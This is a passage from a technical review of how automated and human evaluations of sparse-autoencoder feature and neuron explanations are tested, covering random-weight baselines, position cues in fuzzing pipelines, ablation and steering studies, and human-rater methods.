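A metric can give wrong labels lower scores and still be poor evidence that a model has learned anything. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. One version was the model before training. For two others, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance. They replaced all the weights in one of these, and in the other they kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the model's input and output.

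The control kept the trained weights but replaced each token's input vector with fresh noise at every occurrence, so repeated words had different vectors. Llama 3.1 70B then wrote and scored explanations for 100 features from each SAE.

In the largest model, the fuzzing scores of the trained and random versions overlapped, and only the control was near chance. Training the SAEs on ten times as much text made little difference in the two smaller models where the team tried it. But random versions of the smallest models scored relatively low. This fits an earlier result by Bricken and colleagues, whose scores clearly separated a trained one-layer model from a random one.

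Explanations of features from a random model can be accurate. A word such as "papers" enters the model as the same vector each time, and random layers still transform it in a consistent way, so an SAE can learn a feature for it. Heap and colleagues list a feature from an untrained model whose strongest examples all have "papers" as the active token, and whose explanation names that word. The input and exclusivity claims may well be true of this feature, but its score doesn't show that the model had learned a concept. A high average score can thus justify using explanations to predict activations, but it is weak evidence that an SAE has found something the model learned in training.

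Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random models with another measure, which was how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. Features of random models tended to fire on one or a few tokens, while in trained models the spread grew from layer to layer. The trained 6.9-billion-parameter model also had features that fired on many different tokens and still scored well, but its random versions did not. The paper therefore claims only that average scores don't reveal what a model has learned, not that SAEs miss it.

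Some explanations were poor even for these simple features. In one untrained model, a feature fires on the token "trainers", and its three strongest examples are about tennis lessons, medical simulators and Asics shoes. The explanation listed nouns for people who train others, along with units of measurement and technical abbreviations.

### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained model and randomised part of the SAE. They built three baselines:

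- *Frozen decoder*: each feature's direction stays at its random starting value, and the encoder learns as usual.
- *Soft-frozen decoder*: each direction may move, but its cosine similarity to the starting value must stay at 0.8 or more.
- *Frozen encoder*: the weights that determine when a feature fires stay random, and only the thresholds and the decoder learn.

For each SAE on Gemma 2 2B, GPT-4o-mini described 200 features from up to 15 of their strongest examples, then classified 50 activating and 50 random texts per feature. With one common SAE design, accuracy averaged 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one. With the frozen encoder, about 30% of features scored above 0.7. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that current metrics can't establish that an SAE has learned meaningful features. They present this as a criticism of the metrics, not of SAEs.

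The comparison between 0.88 and 0.90 is less damaging than it looks, because the soft-frozen SAE is far from random. With w₀ as the starting direction and u as any direction at right angles to it, both of length 1, the rule allows the feature to move to

w = 0.8w₀ + 0.6u

Its cosine similarity to u is then 0.6. Two random directions in this model's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so training can still move a feature a long way towards something meaningful. More importantly, the encoder learns freely in this baseline, and the test only measures when a feature fires. The frozen encoder is the stricter baseline for an explanation score, and it did clearly worse. Even so, many features with random encoder weights scored above 0.7, which is worrying because a paper could present any of them as interpretable.

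The interpretability scores also come from a single run. The team repeated the training three times for two other measures, which test whether single features track a concept and whether changing features edits the model's answers. According to the abstract, the baselines match the trained SAEs, but in the paper's significance tests the trained SAEs were better in 21 of 30 comparisons on the first measure and 20 of 30 on the second.

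Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on data with a known answer. They generated activation vectors in 100 dimensions from 3,200 random directions, with about 20 active at a time and some active far more often than others. All four SAE designs reconstructed the vectors fairly well, explaining 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 43%. In an easier version where every direction was equally common, it recovered 99.9%. If real SAEs fail in the same way, a label could accurately describe when a feature fires even though the feature matches nothing the model represents.

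### Scores that need no explanation

The standard check on a scorer is the shuffled-explanation control, which repeats the test with another component's explanation. If the score stays high, the scorer must be relying on something other than the explanation. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) adds a second check, which measures how well a simple rule can do on the test without the explanation or the words of the text.

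Neuronpedia stores the results of past fuzzing tests, in which a scorer judges whether the marked tokens of an excerpt fit the explanation. Chen examined 1,001 stored runs on 500 random features of GPT-2 small. The scorers, nearly always Gemini 2.0 Flash or Llama 3.1 70B, averaged a balanced accuracy of 0.838. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the ninth token is marked scored 0.979.

The rule works because of how the pipeline builds its excerpts. It cuts each activating excerpt to 17 tokens around the point of strongest activation, so the peak is the ninth token in 91.3% of them. It then marks every token with at least 30% of the peak activation, which always includes the peak. In silent excerpts it marks tokens at random, but it resets the random-number generator each time, so the marks fall in the same positions in every silent excerpt and rarely on the ninth token.

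The number of marks also reveals whether an excerpt is silent or activating. The pipeline marks an average of 3.6 tokens in silent excerpts and 1.9 in activating ones, because it uses a looser definition of an active token when choosing how many to mark in silent excerpts. A rule that only counts marks scored 0.969.

The result for the ninth-token rule is less certain than the result for the counting rule. Neuronpedia doesn't store which tokens were marked, so Chen reconstructed the marks from the pipeline's code and had to infer which version produced the runs. If the marks in the silent excerpts were placed at random, the ninth-token rule would score 0.880 and would not be reliably better than the scorers. The counting rule doesn't depend on where those marks fall, so it is stronger evidence that the data reveal the answer.

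Chen found similar cues in other data. The fuzzing rows give balanced accuracy, and the last row gives a correlation.

| Data | What the rule uses | Rule | Scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia, GPT-2 small | whether the ninth token is marked | 0.979 | 0.838 |
| Neuronpedia, GPT-2 small | number of marks | 0.969 | 0.838 |
| Neuronpedia, Gemma 2 2B | number of marks | 0.981 | 0.794 |
| Delphi, current version | whether one fixed position is marked | 0.978 | none stored |
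| OpenAI, GPT-2 XL (simulation) | whether the excerpt is among the first five | 0.227 | 0.160 |

The Gemma row covers only 27 runs on 12 features. The current version of Delphi no longer centres its excerpts by default, but it always marks the same position in non-activating excerpts. Chen also found that Delphi's explainer receives 10 of the 50 activating excerpts later used to test its explanation. SAEBench also centres its excerpts but shows them without marks, so these rules don't work on them.

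There is an exact limit on what any rule that reads only the marks can achieve:

balanced accuracy ≤ ½(1 + TV)

The total variation distance (TV) is the largest difference between activating and silent excerpts in how often any pattern of marks occurs. In Delphi, the fixed position is marked in every silent excerpt and in 4.3% of activating ones. That difference of 0.957 is enough for a rule that uses only the marks to score 0.978. If a pipeline drew the marks for silent excerpts from the same distribution as those for activating ones, TV would be zero and no such rule could beat guessing. Chen derived this remedy but did not build a test set with it.

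A cue in the data is harmful only if scorers use it, and most of the evidence suggests they don't use the marks alone. For each of three scorers, Chen found 16 excerpts from the first 50 features where the ninth-token rule gives the wrong answer. The scorers were right on 14, 14 and 15 of them. The random explanations of Paulo and colleagues and the noise control of Heap and colleagues also scored near chance on fuzzing. If those excerpts carried similar cues, a scorer that relied on the cues would have done much better. Whether the scorers use the counting cue is less clear, because they did somewhat better on features where counting also worked well.

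Models trained on such data are at more risk. Chen trained a small scorer on stored excerpts, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.526 with the true activations of new features. The same model trained without explanations reached 0.438, or 83% of that, so most of the scorer's performance did not require explanations. On excerpts without the position cue, the correlation for the scorer trained with explanations fell to 0.193.

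### Separating excerpts from tokens

A simulator can score fairly well on OpenAI's test sets by identifying which excerpts activate a neuron, without identifying which tokens do. These sets mix a neuron's strongest excerpts with random ones, and the published files list the five strongest first. Chen's rule, which predicts a constant activation throughout those five and zero elsewhere, beat GPT-4's simulator on 287 of 400 neurons. The rule relies on the order of the excerpts, which GPT-4 did not have access to.

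The correlation splits exactly into two parts:

r = r_w · √(1 − η²) · √(1 − η̂²) + r_b · η · η̂

Here η² is the share of the variance in the true activations that comes from differences between the excerpts' averages, and η̂² is the same share for the predictions. r_b is the correlation between the true and predicted averages, and r_w is the correlation between the true and predicted activations after subtracting each excerpt's average. In the invented "liquids leaking" example from the previous section, 0.78 of the 0.87 score comes from variation within the two excerpts and 0.09 from the difference between them.

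A prediction that is constant within each excerpt can score at most η, which averages 0.288 on OpenAI's neurons. Someone who knew only the true average of each excerpt would therefore easily beat GPT-4's score of 0.160, so a score on this benchmark isn't enough to show that an explanation identifies the right tokens.

Chen removed the position cue by cutting new 64-token excerpts from ordinary web text, with the peak at a random place. Each of the 49 features normally had five activating excerpts and five random ones. The best rule based on a single fixed position scored only 0.015 on these excerpts. The main scorer was Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities for a set of permitted answers instead of writing text. It scored 0.331 with the real explanations and 0.013 with shuffled ones. About 0.285 of the 0.331 came from differences within excerpts, so Jev must have used the explanations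 to find the right tokens.

TypeSafe AI, the company that sells Jev, has not disclosed the model's design or training data. Chen declares no affiliation with or funding from the company, and used Jev through its public interface. The main finding doesn't depend on Jev alone, because the open model Llama 3.1 8B also did much better with real explanations than with shuffled ones, scoring 0.194 against 0.019. The Llama result is weaker evidence, since a rule given the best position for each feature in hindsight did about as well. The study is a single-author preprint, and Chen plans to release the code only on publication.

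Chen did not find that the cues change which features score highest. Jev's scores were higher on Neuronpedia's stored excerpts than on the new ones for 44 of 49 features, though the new excerpts were also longer and included a larger share of random text. The features ranked similarly on both sets, with a rank correlation of 0.73. A test planned in advance did not show that the position cue had reordered them, but with 49 features and one scorer, it could easily have missed a moderate effect. In simulations, the test detected an effect only when the cue contributed at least 60% of the weight in the scores.

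## Evidence from changing the component's activity

A component can fire on exactly the right texts and still have no effect on what the model writes. In the terms that Huang and colleagues use, a model may encode a concept without using it. Prediction tests can't tell the two apart because they only record activations. To find out what a component does, researchers change its activation and compare the model's output with and without the change. They usually do this in one of three ways:

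- *Ablation* sets the activation to zero or to its average. If the invented leak feature helps the model continue "the memo leaked", ablating it should make the model worse at predicting the next word.
- *Amplification*, or steering, raises the activation, so that researchers can see what the model writes more often.
- *Swapping* gives the component the activation it had on a different text. If the activation carries a particular piece of information, the output should change to fit the other text.

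### Predicted activations in place of real ones

OpenAI used an intervention to score explanations in its 2023 work on GPT-2 XL. As Atkinson and Feucht describe it, the scorer predicts the neuron's activations from the explanation, and the pipeline runs the model with these predictions in place of the true activations. For comparison, it also runs the model with the neuron held at its average activation. The score is

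ablation score = 1 − D(predicted) / D(average)

Here D is the average Jensen–Shannon divergence between the altered and original output distributions, which measures how much they differ. If holding the neuron at its average activation gives a D of 0.010 and using the predicted activations gives 0.004, the score is 0.6. A score of 1 means the predictions leave the output unchanged, and 0 means they do no better than the average.

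Atkinson and Feucht call this the gold standard of OpenAI's two scores. It improves on correlation by penalizing a wrong prediction only as much as the error changes the model's output. But it doesn't test the output claim. An explanation such as "liquids leaking" could score 1 by predicting every activation correctly, even if nobody could guess from it what the neuron makes the model write. The score is also uninformative for a neuron with almost no effect, because both divergences are close to zero.

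### Swapping activations between prompts

Huang and colleagues tested the explanations from the same collection in two ways, first for when the neurons fire and then for what they do. They drew 300 explanations at random from the roughly 1,700 with a simulation score of at least 0.8, the top 0.6% of the collection. (Feldhus and Kopf give the lower figure of about 1,000.)

For the first test, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit each explanation and put each one in a sentence. The researchers also searched a large corpus for strings that activated the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether these fit the explanation. On average, only 64% of the strings that fit an explanation activated the neuron, and only 50% of the strings that activated it fit the explanation. Vague wording probably doesn't explain these low scores, because the researchers checked the results by hand and removed ambiguous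 cases. One neuron with the explanation "days of the week" fired on a sentence about Wednesday but not on one about Thursday. It also fired on a sentence about Philadelphia.

Explanations with high simulation scores could still contain such errors because OpenAI computed the scores on ten excerpts, five of them random. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" but its explanation also covers "2001". If one excerpt in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random excerpts contains it is about 0.5%, so the score will almost never reveal the error. Among the 300 explanations, the simulation score had a correlation of −0.1 with accuracy on the new test, but all the scores were between 0.8 and 1, and a range this narrow would weaken any correlation.

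Huang and colleagues also used a linear probe to try to predict from several neurons at once whether a string fits an explanation. They compared neurons that had the most similar explanations with neurons chosen at random from the same layer. The table gives F1 scores.

| Neurons used | Chosen by explanation | Chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| 1, no probe | 0.56 | 0.00 |
| 1, with probe | 0.60 | 0.29 |
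| 2, with probe | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| 4, with probe | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| 16, with probe | 0.73 | 0.69 |

With 16 neurons, choosing them by their explanations works hardly better than choosing them at random. Information about a concept seems to be spread over so many neurons that almost any 16 contain much of it. This also makes it unlikely that the model depends on any single neuron for the concept.

The second test replaced a neuron's activation on one prompt with its activation on another. For example, researchers run the model on "The year after 2023 is" but give the neuron the activation it had on "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron carries the year, the model should answer 2001 instead of 2024. Huang and colleagues built similar tasks, such as converting units, choosing a verb's tense and naming a country's capital. The tasks cover concepts that appear in about 80,000 of the explanations,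 or 27% of the collection.

For each concept, they ranked the neurons by how well the explanation scored, swapped the top 1%, 6% and so on up to 100%, and counted how often the answer changed as expected. On most tasks, neurons chosen this way did about as well as randomly chosen ones. On numbers they did better than random, but far worse than neurons chosen by a simple alternative method, which picked those whose activations best separated the concept from other tokens in the test prompts. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons by this alternative measure, more than a thousand, accounted for 80% of the effect. The team found no task on which swapping a single neuron changed the model's behaviour.

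The simple alternative had an unfair advantage, since it used the test prompts to choose its neurons. But choosing neurons to edit by their explanations also worked little better than choosing them at random. The result is less conclusive about any single explanation, because the test counts only complete changes of answer, so a neuron that made "2001" slightly more likely would count as having no effect. The study also covers only the neurons of one older model, and Huang and colleagues caution against applying the results directly to other architectures. SAE features could do better, since one feature can represent a direction spread over many neurons.

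### Scoring what an amplified feature produces

Paulo and colleagues developed a score for the effects of SAE features. For each feature, they take 30 prompts that end at the first token on which the feature fires. The model continues each prompt by up to eight tokens, once normally and once with the feature amplified. A scorer then reads each text, followed by a statement that the passage contains an amplified amount of something. The method measures how likely the scorer is to fill in the explanation z at that point:

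S = E[log p(z | altered text)] − E[log p(z | normal text)]

If the scorer gives the explanation a probability of 0.001 after the normal text and 0.02 after the amplified text, that pair contributes ln 20, or about 3.0. A score of zero means the amplified text provides no more evidence for the explanation than the normal text.

Amplification strength needs to be the same across comparisons. Strong enough amplification makes the model produce the same few tokens whatever the prompt, and a label for those tokens will score well for almost any feature. Paulo and colleagues therefore adjust each feature's amplification until it changes the model's next-token probabilities by a fixed amount, measured as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the normal output.

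They compared the features of a trained SAE on Gemma 2 9B with two baselines, an SAE with random directions and the trained SAE with its explanations shuffled among features. The trained SAE with its own explanations scored clearly higher than both. Scores also rose in later layers, probably because these are closer to the output. The random directions had no interpretable effects even there, so being close to the output was not enough for a good score. Intervention scoring therefore separated learned features from random ones better than the average fuzzing scores did in the study by Heap and colleagues.

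In layer 32, features with higher fuzzing scores had slightly lower intervention scores. The two tests scored different explanations of each feature. Fuzzing scored one based on the texts that activate the feature, and intervention scored one based on the tokens it promotes. The negative correlation therefore suggests that some features are easier to describe by their effects than by their inputs, but it doesn't show how well an explanation based on activating texts predicts a feature's effects.

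Gur-Arieh and colleagues address that question more directly by testing the same description against both the feature's inputs and its outputs. For the input test, a language model writes one set of texts that should activate the feature and another that should not, and the description passes if average activation is higher on the first set. For the output test, the researchers generate text with the feature set to a high value, do the same with a different feature, and check whether the description fits the first feature's text better. The label "business and finance" for the feature that promotes talk of war would probably pass the input test and fail the output test.

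Both tests are fairly easy to pass. The input test requires only a difference in the right direction, of any size. The difficulty of the output test depends on the other feature. If that feature promotes cooking terms, even a vague description of the war feature will fit the war texts better. A feature about violent crime would be a much harder comparison. FADE's faithfulness measure also tests whether the concept in a label appears in the model's output when the feature's activation changes.

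### Predicting effects from the weights

Amplification requires the model to generate text for every feature. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, try to predict a feature's effects from weights alone, then check the predictions with ablation. They use the feature's decoder direction to find the tokens it promotes, as Gur-Arieh and colleagues do. They also compare its encoder weights with the model's token embeddings to find the input tokens most likely to activate it. For one feature in layer 27 of Gemma 2 9B, the most promoted tokens include "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "chilled".

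Liu and Deng classify a feature as semantic if its ten top tokens have similar spellings and similar embeddings, and if its effect is concentrated on a few tokens. On the output side, an average of 24% of features in Gemma 2 2B meet these criteria, compared with 26% in Gemma 2 9B and 21% in Llama 3.1 8B. These shares depend heavily on the thresholds. For Gemma 2 9B, the share is 50% with lenient thresholds and 10% with strict ones. The spelling rule may also exclude features for broad topics, whose tokens often have very different spellings. The results therefore don't show that three quarters of features have no meaning.

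The pattern across layers is more stable. In Llama, features that match input tokens are mostly in the first third of the model, while those that match output tokens become more common towards the end, where they exceed 50%. This fits the higher intervention scores that Paulo and colleagues found in later layers. It also suggests that labels written only from activating texts are most likely to miss something important for features in late layers.

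Some features may mainly influence attention. At each token, an attention head computes a query, which helps determine which tokens it attends to, and a key, which helps determine how strongly later tokens attend to this one. Liu and Deng calculate how a feature's direction would change the queries and keys in the next layer. They call a feature a query specialist if some head would give more than 95% of its attention to ten other features, and a key hub if the ten features that attend to it most would give it more than 25% of their attention on average. By these definitions, 54% of features in Gemma 2 9B are query specialists and 6% are key hubs, compared with 10% and 1% in Llama. A label such as "legal clauses" might correctly describe the texts that activate a feature, but it would not describe either role.

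The researchers tested up to 100 features of each kind per layer in Gemma 2 9B and Llama. For each feature, they took the text that activates it most, set the feature's activation to zero and measured the effect. They then did the same with another feature that was active at the same token but did not meet the criteria. The table gives the range of medians across layers.

| What changed | Selected feature | Comparison feature | Selected feature had the larger effect |
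|---|---|---|---|
| Output score of the top promoted token | 0.8–7.1 | 0.02–0.13 | 88–100% of pairs |
| Attention from the token (query specialists) | 0.010–0.246 | 0.00004–0.0017 | 93–100% |
| Attention to the token (key hubs) | 0.0001–0.0029 | 0.00001–0.0002 | 88–98% |

The first and third rows are absolute changes, and the second is a KL divergence.

The weights clearly help predict effects, but the comparison exaggerates how much. Ablation removes the feature's activation multiplied by its decoder direction. Liu and Deng matched the pairs on the length of the direction but not on the activation. They measured each selected feature at its peak, and the comparison feature at whatever activation it had on that text. If the selected feature has an activation of 40 and the comparison feature has an activation of 2, ablating the selected feature removes 20 times as much from the model. Some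 of the difference in every row must come from this mismatch.

A further problem with the first row is that the researchers chose the token because the selected feature promotes it, so they had no reason to expect the other feature to affect it much. Ablating the selected features also changed the whole next-token distribution far more, with a median KL divergence of 0.016 to 0.38, compared with 0.005 or less for the others. This measure avoids the problem with the choice of token, but not the one with the activations. A comparison that also matched the activations would show how much the type of feature matters.

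### Coffee, coffins and other surprises

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, examined individual features of Llama 3.1 8B, using public SAEs and the labels on Neuronpedia. They first reproduced the kind of result that Templeton and colleagues reported for Claude. A layer 18 feature labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" fired on coffee words in English, German and Japanese, and amplifying it changed the model's continuation of "My favorite drink is" from a margarita to coffee.

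A feature in layer 29 is labelled "references to coffee", but it fires on the token "coff", including in "coffin". The researchers gave the model a sentence in which five people at a funeral lowered something. The model normally continued with "coffin", but when they suppressed the feature, it used words such as "casket". The input and output tests are therefore consistent with each other but not with the label. Similarly, a feature labelled as being about Morocco fires on words containing "mor", such as "morsel" and "morals", and steering it also affects these words.

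Another label, "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences", is too narrow. The feature also fires on "exposure" in photography, and suppressing it removed the word from a text about camera settings. An explainer that had seen such a text might have written a better label. These errors are easy to find once someone thinks of the right word to try, but a detection test that uses random texts on which the feature does not fire would rarely include one that mentions a coffin.

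Labels were also a poor way to choose between similar features. Layer 18 has five features whose labels mention coffee. Ronge and colleagues chose ten terms to fit each label, but the features generally did not fire most strongly on their own terms. One of the five, labelled as being about drinks such as wine and coffee, did not fire on "coffee" alone but did fire on "cup of poison". Three features in different layers have the same label, "references to coffee", but fire on different words and have different effects when amplified.

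Some of the steering results are harder to interpret. With a tennis feature at a coefficient of 1, the model's favourite sport changed from baseball to soccer, and it changed to tennis only at 2. A feature about the effects of coffee on health made the model choose coffee at 5 but a cup of hot tea at 6 and 8. Amplifying a pigeon feature made it name the American robin as an example of a bird. Each text is a single sample, generated with some randomness and a fixed seed. A small change to the model's probabilities could turn baseball into soccer by chance, so showing that the feature has this effect would take many samples at each setting. The evidence that the "coff" feature fires on "coffin" is much stronger, because activations don't depend on random sampling.

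Ronge and colleagues say that their examples are not representative, so the study can't establish how often labels are wrong, but it does show that a plausible label is not enough for safety-critical uses, where a single feature with an unexpected effect could matter. They also cite a footnote in *Scaling Monosemanticity* reporting that a feature's activation is a much worse predictor of the effect of ablating it than an estimate based on its direction. An auditor who looks only at the most active features may therefore miss those that most affect the output.

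### Limits of interventions

Amplification can put a feature far outside its normal range, as in the code error experiments in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, so the model's response may reflect a state that never occurs in ordinary use. Ablation avoids extreme values, since an SAE feature is zero on most tokens. Swapping also uses a value that the component had on some text, although that value may be unusual in combination with the rest of the new text. Matching intervention strengths by their effect on the output, as Paulo and colleagues do, makes features comparable but doesn't guarantee that the model would reach the resulting state on its own.

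Researchers also have a lot of freedom in choosing the strength. In the examples that Ronge and colleagues count as successful, the coefficients range from 2 to 15. Trying several strengths and reporting the one whose output fits the label gives much weaker evidence than fixing the strength beforehand.

Ablation can miss a role that several components share. If a model has five coffee features and a researcher removes one, the other four may keep the output almost the same. Liu and Deng describe a simple case where two features split one direction x into αx and (1 − α)x. If α is one half, ablating either feature removes only half of the concept's contribution. Later components may also compensate for the loss. An unchanged output is therefore weak evidence that a component has no role.

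Researchers can reduce this problem by changing components in groups. In the swaps by Huang and colleagues, effects grew with the number of neurons swapped, and in the middle and late layers they appeared only after swaps across several consecutive layers. But a group result can't confirm the label of any one component in the group. Researchers can also measure the effect in the next layer, as Liu and Deng do for attention, before later layers can compensate, but this doesn't show whether the final output changes.

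A feature's measured effect also depends on the text used in the test. Liu and Deng ablated features on the text that activates them most, so their results show what a feature can do at its peak. Its effect at an ordinary activation may be much smaller or different. Paulo and colleagues draw their prompts from five levels of activation, which represents ordinary use better. But they average over all the prompts, so a feature that matters in only one kind of text could get a low score. For example, if the leak feature affects the output only in news reports, and these make up a tenth of the prompts, nine tenths of the average will come from texts where the feature has no effect.

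Finally, someone has to judge whether the changed output fits the explanation. Paulo and colleagues use the same model family and size, Llama 3.1 8B, to write and score the explanations, so the scorer may give higher scores to associations that the explainer shares. Their shuffled explanations rule out a scorer that rates every label equally, but not one that shares the explainer's mistakes. Huang and colleagues and Liu and Deng avoid a judge by checking for a particular answer or measuring a change in probabilities. This is more objective, but it works only when researchers can specify the expected effect in advance. They can do that for a label such as "years", where the model should answer 2001, but for "deception" they would first have to decide what a more deceptive answer looks like, and then find a person or a model to recognise it.

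## Evidence from human judges

If one model writes an explanation and another scores it, both may make the same mistake, and the score won't reveal it. In 2023, OpenAI had people write their own explanations and judge those written by models. Its human contractors wrote explanations of GPT-2 XL's neurons that scored higher in simulation than GPT-4's, though their scores were still low. When people ranked several explanations of the same neuron, they tended to prefer those with higher simulation scores, especially when the scores were far apart, which suggested that the score was a fair substitute for human opinion. But the raters saw the same kind of sample that was used for scoring, a few top-activating excerpts and a few random ones, so they could easily have missed the same errors on other texts.

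The comparison by Paulo and colleagues showed that by 2025 people had lost most of their advantage over models in writing explanations. They may still be useful as judges, depending on what researchers ask them to judge.

### Ratings beyond the top examples

In most human studies of vision neurons, raters look at the images that activate a neuron most strongly and say how well a description fits them. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, object that this measures only recall, the share of images activating the neuron that fit the description. If a neuron fires on pets but its strongest images all show dogs, raters will probably approve both "dogs", which is too narrow, and "animals", which is too broad.

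The published version of this work, *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2026), gives raters a different task. They read an explanation, look at 15 images and select those that show the concept it describes, without seeing the neuron's activations. The explanation's score is the correlation between these labels and the activations over 50,000 images.

Having three raters label every image would cost about $600 per explanation. A random sample is cheaper, but it rarely contains a rare concept. If 50 of the 50,000 images show an ibex, about five in six random samples of 180 images will contain none, and the correlation can't be calculated. The researchers therefore sample the images that probably matter most to the correlation. They draw image x with probability

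q(x) = 0.8 · |a(x) · c(x)| / Σ|a · c| + 0.2 / N

Here a is the neuron's activation and c is a guess at whether the image shows the concept, both measured in standard deviations from their averages. N is the number of images. The guess comes from SigLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a phrase. An image that is ten times as likely to be chosen as under random sampling counts a tenth as much, which corrects for the uneven selection. SigLIP's mistakes therefore mainly make the estimate noisier. In simulations with 180 images and no rater errors, the method cut the average relative error from 68% to 9% for concepts that SigLIP recognised almost perfectly, but it hardly helped where SigLIP did little better than chance.

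The raters, whom the researchers hired through Amazon Mechanical Turk, gave the wrong answer about 23% of the time. For a rare concept, this is a serious problem. If 10 of 1,000 images show the concept, a rater with this error rate will mark about 8 of them and another 228 that don't show it. The researchers therefore combine the ratings with Bayes' rule. If k of m raters say the concept is present, and its probability before any ratings was π, then the odds that it is really present are

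π / (1 − π) · (0.77 / 0.23)^(2k − m)

When π is 5%, two votes out of three give a probability of only 15%, and three out of three give 66%. A majority vote would treat both cases as certain. The main analysis uses SigLIP's estimate for each image as π.

The sampling method cut the number of images needed about 13-fold, and Bayes' rule cut the ratings per image about 3-fold. Together they cut the cost of a study of 1,000 explanations from about $90,000 to $2,160. That study compared five methods on 100 neurons from each of two image classifiers. The table shows the correlations averaged over both classifiers, once with SigLIP's estimates as π and once with π fixed at 5%, which leaves SigLIP out of the ratings.

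| Method | Source of the explanation | With SigLIP | Human ratings only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | one concept from a list, fitted to all activations | 0.213 | 0.114 |
| CLIP-Dissect | one concept from a list, matched by an image-text model | 0.146 | 0.098 |
| INVERT | the class label that best separates active images | 0.132 | 0.081 |
| MAIA | an agent that runs experiments | 0.112 | 0.072 |
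| Describe-and-Dissect | language models that describe the top images | 0.104 | 0.085 |

The researchers think Linear Explanations did best because it is the only one of the five methods designed to fit the whole range of activations. They say that MAIA and Describe-and-Dissect focus on the most strongly activating images, so their explanations are often too specific, and that these explanations also vary more in quality.

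The size of Linear Explanations' lead is less certain than the first column suggests, because the method also uses SigLIP to choose its concept, and including SigLIP's estimates in the ratings may favour it. Human raters are supposed to prevent this kind of shared error. With human ratings only, Linear Explanations still came first on both classifiers, but its lead over CLIP-Dissect was no longer statistically significant. Oikarinen and Weng developed both methods. Even the best average is low, so most of the explanations described their neurons poorly.

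The study also estimates that crowd workers improve accuracy only modestly. In a validation test on ten neurons, SigLIP's labels alone had an error only about 15% higher than the combined method's. Human ratings alone needed about 800 judgements per explanation to match SigLIP, more than the 540 the main study collected. The concepts in this test were ImageNet classes, which suit SigLIP well, so people may add more when the concepts are unusual.

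More careful raters would also help. Fleiss's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance and 1 when raters always agree, was between 0.19 and 0.27 in the main study, but 0.77 when three of the researchers labelled images from the validation test. Some of the crowd raters' disagreement came from the explanations, since nobody can reliably say which images show "Undetermined Selectivity", one of MAIA's answers.

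### Finding the text that doesn't belong

Raters can also judge a feature without reading any explanation. In the main test of *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, a rater reads five 32-token excerpts and has to pick the intruder. Four of the excerpts activate the feature at a similar strength, while the intruder activates other features but not this one. For the invented leak feature, the rater might see four excerpts about leaks and one about bus timetables. Random guessing succeeds 20% of the time.

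Paulo and Belrose, who wrote the paper, were the human judges for 105 SAE features from the 135-million-parameter model SmolLM2. They found the intruder 64% of the time on average, and 78% of the time when the other four excerpts came from the top tenth of activations. Their accuracy was above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven. Accuracy was lower for weak activations but still well above chance, so excerpts with weaker activations usually had something recognisable in common.

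Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked the features much as the human raters did, with a rank correlation of 0.83. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B agreed with them less (0.52). The two human raters' scores had a correlation of 0.87 on the 40 features they both rated, but each rater saw only three to five sets of excerpts per feature. The human raters mostly did better than Claude, which suggests that the model wasn't relying on patterns too obscure for people to notice. A capable model can therefore probably replace people in this test when the aim is to rank features.

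A cheaper version uses a small embedding model to compare the excerpts. For an activating excerpt q, it calculates

Δ = average similarity of q to other activating excerpts − average similarity of q to silent excerpts

Δ is high if the activating excerpts resemble one another. Scores from this method correlated with the human intruder scores at 0.78 after Paulo and Belrose trained the embedding model on features that already did well on fuzzing and detection, and at 0.42 without that training.

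Fuzzing, which uses explanations, had a correlation of 0.77 with the human scores, while detection had only 0.48. A poor detection score is therefore weak evidence that people would find the feature incoherent. The score may be low because the explanation is bad or because the scorer can't apply it.

The marks in the excerpts may have made the intruder easier to find. The test marks the active tokens in the four activating excerpts and random tokens in the intruder. If four excerpts have marks on nouns and the fifth has marks on "of" and a comma, a rater could pick the fifth without understanding what the others share. Paulo and Belrose don't report a version of the test without marks.

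### Experts against an agent and Delphi

In a 2026 post on LessWrong, Parkhamchuk and Payne tested whether experts could explain features better than automated methods. They first read Delphi's explanations of 50 features from an SAE on Gemma 2 2B and judged that 19 of them failed. Seven were too broad or too narrow, and seven described inputs when the feature was better described by its effect on the output. Three were hard to read, and two were wrong. One wrong explanation was "short substrings", for a feature that fires on tokens ending in "u".

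They then built an agent that could test its own example texts, steer the model and score its drafts. Interpretability researchers also wrote explanations, using Neuronpedia to test prompts and steer features. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the explanations from all three sources on 27 features.

| Test | Experts | Agent | Delphi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 58.0% | 80.9% | 85.1% |
| Fuzzing | 58.9% | 76.5% | 78.8% |
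| Embedding | 85.9% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Average of the three | 67.6% | 81.6% | 83.8% |
| Features with the best score | 1 | 13 | 13 |

The post's summary compares 58% for the experts with 82% for the agent and 84% for Delphi. But the 58% is a detection score, while the other two figures are averages of all three tests. The experts' average on the three tests is 67.6%, which is still far below both.

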